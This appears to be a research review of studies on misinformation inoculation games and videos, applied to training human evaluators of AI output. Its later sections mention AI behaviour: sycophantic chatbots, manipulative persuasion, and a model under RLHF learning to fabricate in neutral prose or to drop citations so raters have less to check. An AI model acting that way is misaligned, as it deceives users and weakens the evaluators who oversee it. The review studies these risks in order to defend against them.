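In the largest study, 13,564 players did get better at telling true items from false ones, with the AUC rising from 0.88 to 0.91. But they rated only three false items, written by the researchers, and two true ones, taken from major news events. Many players would have known that the true items were true, so a general rise in suspicion would have affected mainly the false items and looked like an improvement in telling the two apart.

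Modirrousta-Galian and Higham conclude that the games don't improve discrimination when the true and false items are comparable. Their figures give stronger evidence that the games increase doubt than that they fail to improve discrimination. In the eight groups that played a game, the AUC rose by an unweighted average of 0.02, compared with almost nothing in the five control groups. That is a gain of about 0.1 in d′, which is probably too small to detect in a study of 50 or 100 people. Doubt rose by 0.15 among players and 0.04 in the control groups.

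Four teams of psychology students at the University of Victoria in Canada tried to reproduce one of the favourable studies. *Mixed News about the Bad News Game* (Graham, Skov and colleagues, 2023) reports the results for 353 students, of whom 180 played Bad News and the rest played Tetris. The students rated 24 false tweets and 8 true ones, compared with 18 and 3 in the original study. Among Bad News players, belief in the false tweets fell by 0.58 standard deviations and belief in the true tweets by 0.51. Their ability to tell true tweets from false ones, measured by AUC, did not change detectably, and a Bayesian test favoured no effect on this ability by about eight to one.

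One of the four teams found a slightly larger fall for false tweets than for true ones. Still, this study is the clearest evidence that Bad News makes people doubt true information as well as false. It had a control group and more true items than usual, and the researchers had neither made the game nor led the criticism of it.

An earlier study of 1,002 people in India found that their ability to tell real headlines from fake ones improved by 0.45 standard deviations after they played the Bad News game. But all the participants rated one set of headlines before the game and another afterwards, so the second set may just have been easier. *Re-Examining the Bad News Game*, by Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, repeated the test in a preregistered study of 150 Indian participants and swapped the two sets for about half of them. The AUC, a measure of how well participants told real headlines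 from fake ones (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), was 0.73 before the game and 0.72 after it.

The change in discrimination was 0.04 standard deviations, with a margin of error of about 0.16. This makes an improvement of 0.45 very unlikely for these participants, but a gain as small as the one in the older data remains possible. The study is also only weak evidence that the game increases doubt, which rose just from 0.05 to 0.09, possibly by chance.

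### The evidence for better discrimination

Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2025) also used signal detection theory in *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation*, but reached the opposite conclusion. Across 33 experiments with 37,025 participants, they found that both games and videos improved discrimination and neither made people more sceptical or more credulous overall.

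Modirrousta-Galian and Higham studied only two games, while Simchon and colleagues also included videos. Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues (2022), in *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media*, developed five short videos, each about one manipulation technique, such as emotional language or scapegoating. Videos may work better than games, but this can't fully explain why the two sides disagree, because Simchon and colleagues report that games improved discrimination as well.

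The test items may matter more. In the videos' original trials, researchers wrote some posts that used a manipulation technique and others that were neutral, and participants had to tell them apart. Watching a video about emotional language should make people better at this. But recognising emotional language is a different skill from recognising falsehood, since a genuine complaint can be furious and a forged study can be calm. If many of the 33 experiments used posts like these, both sides could be right about what they measured.

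In *Helping people spot misinformation*, Stafford points out that all 33 experiments came from the same extended research group. Pooling more of them would not remove any flaw they shared, such as unrealistic examples of misinformation. One of Simchon's co-authors, Sander van der Linden, also helped to develop Bad News. The critics' evidence has a similar weakness, because Modirrousta-Galian and Higham wrote the reanalysis and, with a third author, the Indian replication. Stafford still has doubts, but the 33 experiments moved him back towards thinking that inoculation works.

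The statistical methods differ too. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham calculated an AUC for each person and tested each study separately. With three false items and two true ones, one person's AUC can change only in steps of a twelfth, so it is a crude measure. Simchon and colleagues combined the experiments in a hierarchical Bayesian model, which estimates an overall effect while allowing it to vary, and can detect gains that a single study could miss. This could explain why they found better discrimination. It is harder to see why they found no rise in doubt, since the reanalysis found a statistically significant rise in seven of the eight groups of players.

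Other attempts to combine the evidence have not resolved the dispute:

- *The Impact of Prebunking Interventions Against Misinformation on Discrimination Ability and Criterion* used individual data from 30 experiments with 30,530 participants. It found that inoculation made people more likely to call information false and no better at telling true from false.
- A favourable meta-analysis from 2023 contains serious errors, according to Loughnan, van Stekelenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Concerns Regarding the Methodology of a Psychological Inoculation Meta-Analysis on Misinformation*. They say that its estimate for true information included at least 11 studies that measured something else.
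- *Effects of Prebunking Interventions on Misinformation* covers 40 studies and 85,373 people, but it examined only responses to misleading content, so it can't separate discrimination from doubt.
- Pfänder and Altay (2025), in *Belief in & interventions against misinformation*, describe a broader reanalysis of individual data that was still under way in June 2025. They had coded 13 experiments by then, none of them on inoculation, and had not reached a conclusion.

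Bad News alone probably makes people more doubtful and improves their ability to tell true news from false only slightly, if at all. There is better evidence that the videos teach people to recognise a manipulation technique when a tester asks them to look for it.

### Using the training without a reminder

Roozenbeek and colleagues also ran inoculation videos as YouTube advertisements, reaching about 5.4 million users. Viewers became better at identifying manipulation, but the researchers measured this only with a survey that asked about it directly, and an evaluator has to notice manipulation without being asked.

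*Limited effectiveness of psychological inoculation against misinformation in a social media feed* (Wang, Phillips and colleagues, 2025) tested this in four experiments with 3,832 people. Participants scrolled through a simulated feed and could like or share posts as they normally would. Partway through, they watched either the video about emotional language or an unrelated one.

The inoculation video reduced sharing of emotionally manipulative posts in only one experiment, by 0.16 standard deviations. The feed in that experiment contained only invented posts, either emotionally manipulative or neutral. The effect disappeared when the researchers added invented posts that used other techniques. They also found no meaningful effect on sharing in two experiments with real tweets.

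People sometimes share posts they know are manipulative, so these results may understate what participants had learned. An evaluator also has more reason to be careful than someone scrolling for fun. But the radiologists who saw generated X-rays had professional reasons to be careful too, and most did not mention AI until the researchers did. A question on the review form about whether the evaluator has opened each cited source might prompt her to use her training at the right moment.

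### Feedback

Leder and colleagues tried to make Bad News more effective by adding practice. In their first experiment, 191 people played the game and then rated 12 new posts, nine of them misinformation and three real. About half also had to name the technique in each post and then learned whether they were right. A week later, everyone rated the posts they had seen before the game.

Compared with people who had only played the game, those who also received feedback lowered their ratings of misinformation by a further 0.56 standard deviations (95% interval 0.35 to 0.77) and raised their ratings of real news by 1.03 (0.69 to 1.38). General doubt would have lowered both ratings, so it can't explain this result.

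However, participants in the exercise received praise only for extreme ratings (1 or 2 for misinformation, 6 or 7 for real news). Higham and colleagues used a model to show that people who use the ends of a scale more often can widen the gap between their average ratings of misinformation and real news without judging any better. In a second experiment, with about 300 people in Britain, one group learned only whether each rating was right or wrong, and Leder and colleagues report that the benefit held for different types of feedback.

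The gains were much smaller when Leder and colleagues built feedback into the public game. Seabrooke and colleagues' signal detection results for the 2,558 players show that discrimination improved by 0.06 standard deviations with feedback. Without feedback it changed by −0.05, which was not statistically significant. Feedback may have been more useful for limiting doubt, which rose by 0.16 with feedback and 0.35 without. Leder and colleagues collected the data with and without feedback at different times, so the two groups of players may have differed in other ways.

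*The Impact of Prebunking Interventions Against Misinformation on Discrimination Ability and Criterion* found no significant benefit from feedback. Paying people was the only method it found that improved their ability to tell true information from false without increasing doubt, which is encouraging for companies that already pay their raters.

### How long the effect lasts

Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation*, followed people for about a month after three kinds of inoculation. Some participants also received a booster after eight or nine days. The table gives the effects in standard deviations relative to a control group, with 95% intervals in brackets.

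| Training | What the researchers measured | Immediately | After 8–9 days | After 29 days | After 29 days, with booster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text about climate change | Belief that scientists agree | 0.74 (0.58 to 0.90) | 0.38 (0.21 to 0.56) | 0.28 (0.09 to 0.47) | 0.48 (0.29 to 0.66) |
| Bad News | Distrust of misleading posts | 0.78 (0.54 to 1.02) | 0.24 (−0.01 to 0.50) | not significant | not significant |
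| Video about emotional language | Telling manipulative posts from neutral ones | 0.30 (0.23 to 0.36) | – | 0.23 (0.09 to 0.37) | 0.44 (0.30 to 0.58) |

The rows measure different things, so the larger numbers for the text and the game don't mean they work better than the video. The figures for Bad News cover only misleading posts, so they can't show whether players got worse at telling misleading posts from others or just became less suspicious of all posts again. Either way, most of the effect had disappeared within nine days.

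The content of the booster mattered. The 0.44 in the table comes from a video that reminded people how emotional language works. Showing the original video again gave 0.25, and a video that only warned people about the threat of misinformation gave 0.26, both close to the 0.23 without a booster. How much people remembered of the training predicted its lasting effect better than how motivated they were to resist misinformation. An organisation that runs refresher sessions should therefore teach people again how the manipulation works instead of repeating that fakes are dangerous.

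Maertens and colleagues also suggest that testing people soon after the training acts as a booster. If so, a company that regularly tests its raters would also be refreshing their training.

### Inoculation against AI

*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) summarises an experiment in which inoculation lowered people's trust in AI as a source of information but did not reduce the influence of specific AI-generated falsehoods on their reasoning. An evaluator with this training might say she distrusts chatbots and still accept a statistic that one made up.

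*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) found a similar result for AI that flatters its users or agrees with them too readily. The study compared three kinds of warning label with no label. The labels changed what people thought of the AI but not how much it influenced them. This is a particular concern for RLHF, because a rater who recognises flattery may still prefer the flattering answer.

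Warnings seem to work better against open persuasion. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026), people received a general warning before talking with a model that tried to change their views. One group in the second study also learned about the model's motives. A warning is only one part of an inoculation, though, so the benefit reported in the paper is little evidence of whether weakened examples would add anything.

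*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) reported the largest effect, from an interface that disclosed a chatbot's manipulative tactics to users as they talked to it. On a 100-point scale, people without the interface moved 15.3 points towards the belief the chatbot was promoting, while people with it moved 3.3 points. After adjusting for differences between topics, the interface reduced the shift by 12.1 points (95% interval 7.9 to 16.3).

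The interface is closer to a detection tool than to training, since users did not have to remember anything. The experiment measured only movement towards the chatbot's goal, so it can't show whether the disclosures would also make people resist sound arguments. The interface may have worked better than the labels on sycophantic AI because it disclosed tactics as they occurred, but the two studies differed in many other ways.

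No published trial appears to have trained working AI raters to resist fabricated sources and then counted their errors on both fabricated and genuine ones. Until someone runs one, organisations have to judge how far the results for news headlines apply to AI raters.

### Training working evaluators

The techniques in Bad News are a poor match for what AI evaluators read. A chatbot's answer is usually calm and polite even when it is wrong, and an invented citation looks much like a real one. Seabrooke and colleagues also doubt that the techniques distinguish fake news from real news, because reputable newspapers can publish highly polarised coverage. The mismatch could be worse for complaints about AI systems, because a rater who has learned to distrust emotional language might dismiss an angry message from someone injured by a robot.

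A model that learns from ratings can also adapt to what raters know. If raters learned to mark down fabrications in emotional language but still couldn't recognise those in neutral prose, RLHF would reward the model for fabricating in neutral prose. Rater training should therefore focus on checks that don't depend on style, such as opening a cited source and looking for the claim. A forged source that contains the claim would still pass this check.

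In other respects, paid raters are easier to train than the public. Their employer can:

- give them practice on items whose origin it knows, and tell them immediately whether they were right;
- repeat the practice every few weeks, before the effect fades;
- pay a bonus for accuracy on both genuine and fabricated items.

Training needs to include plenty of true news. Seabrooke and colleagues suggest that the game Bad News may fail to improve players' ability to tell true news from false because it concentrates on misinformation and gives them little help in recognising true news. They also suggest that people may learn more from many labelled examples than from explicit rules, since people often judge headlines better than chance even when they think they are guessing.

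An employer should also avoid the mistakes of the Bad News studies when it checks whether the training worked. It could divide the test items into two comparable sets and have half the raters start with one set and half with the other. A control group that takes the same tests without the training would show how much of any improvement comes from practice.

### When more doubt helps

Even if training only makes people more suspicious, it can still be worth having. This depends on how common fakes are and on what each kind of mistake costs. Suppose training makes an evaluator reject an extra 10% of all fake items and an extra 10% of all genuine ones, roughly the pattern that Graham and colleagues found. With b as the share of items that are fake, the extra doubt is worthwhile if

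b × (cost of accepting a fake) > (1 − b) × (cost of rejecting a genuine item).

An AI agent might ask its supervisor to approve payment of 1,000 invoices, 20 of them forged. Paying a forged invoice loses her employer £5,000, while holding a genuine one for a second check costs £20. If inoculation makes her more doubtful, and she holds two more forged invoices and 98 more genuine ones, her employer saves £10,000 and spends £1,960. The employer gains £8,040, although she has become no better at recognising forgeries.

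A regulator might receive 1,000 complaints about a chatbot, 200 of them fabricated. As in the earlier example, investigating a fabricated complaint wastes a day, and ignoring a genuine one does as much harm as wasting four. The extra doubt saves 20 days on fabricated complaints but leads the regulator to ignore 80 more genuine ones, any of which could be the only sign of a real failure. Ignoring those 80 does as much harm as wasting 320 days.

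Suspicion helps the supervisor but hurts the regulator, even though fakes are ten times as common among the complaints as among the invoices. This is because the supervisor's doubt leads to a quick second check, while the regulator's doubt ends the inquiry. If the regulator could spend ten minutes phoning each complainant she doubts, more suspicion might help her too.

When a rater compares two answers, extra doubt matters mainly if only one cites a source, because it makes her more likely to prefer the one without. The model may learn from such ratings to leave out its sources, which would give evaluators less to check.

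The effect of training also depends on people's existing bias. *Spotting false news and doubting true news* (Pfänder and Altay, 2025) combined data from 67 papers, with 194,438 participants from 40 countries. It found that people distinguish true news from false news fairly well, and are better at recognising false news as false than true news as true, by 0.32 standard deviations. More doubt would therefore probably worsen most people's judgement of news reports. People who judge deepfakes tend to make the opposite mistake and accept too many, so training that increases doubt could improve an evaluator's decisions about videos but worsen her decisions about news reports.
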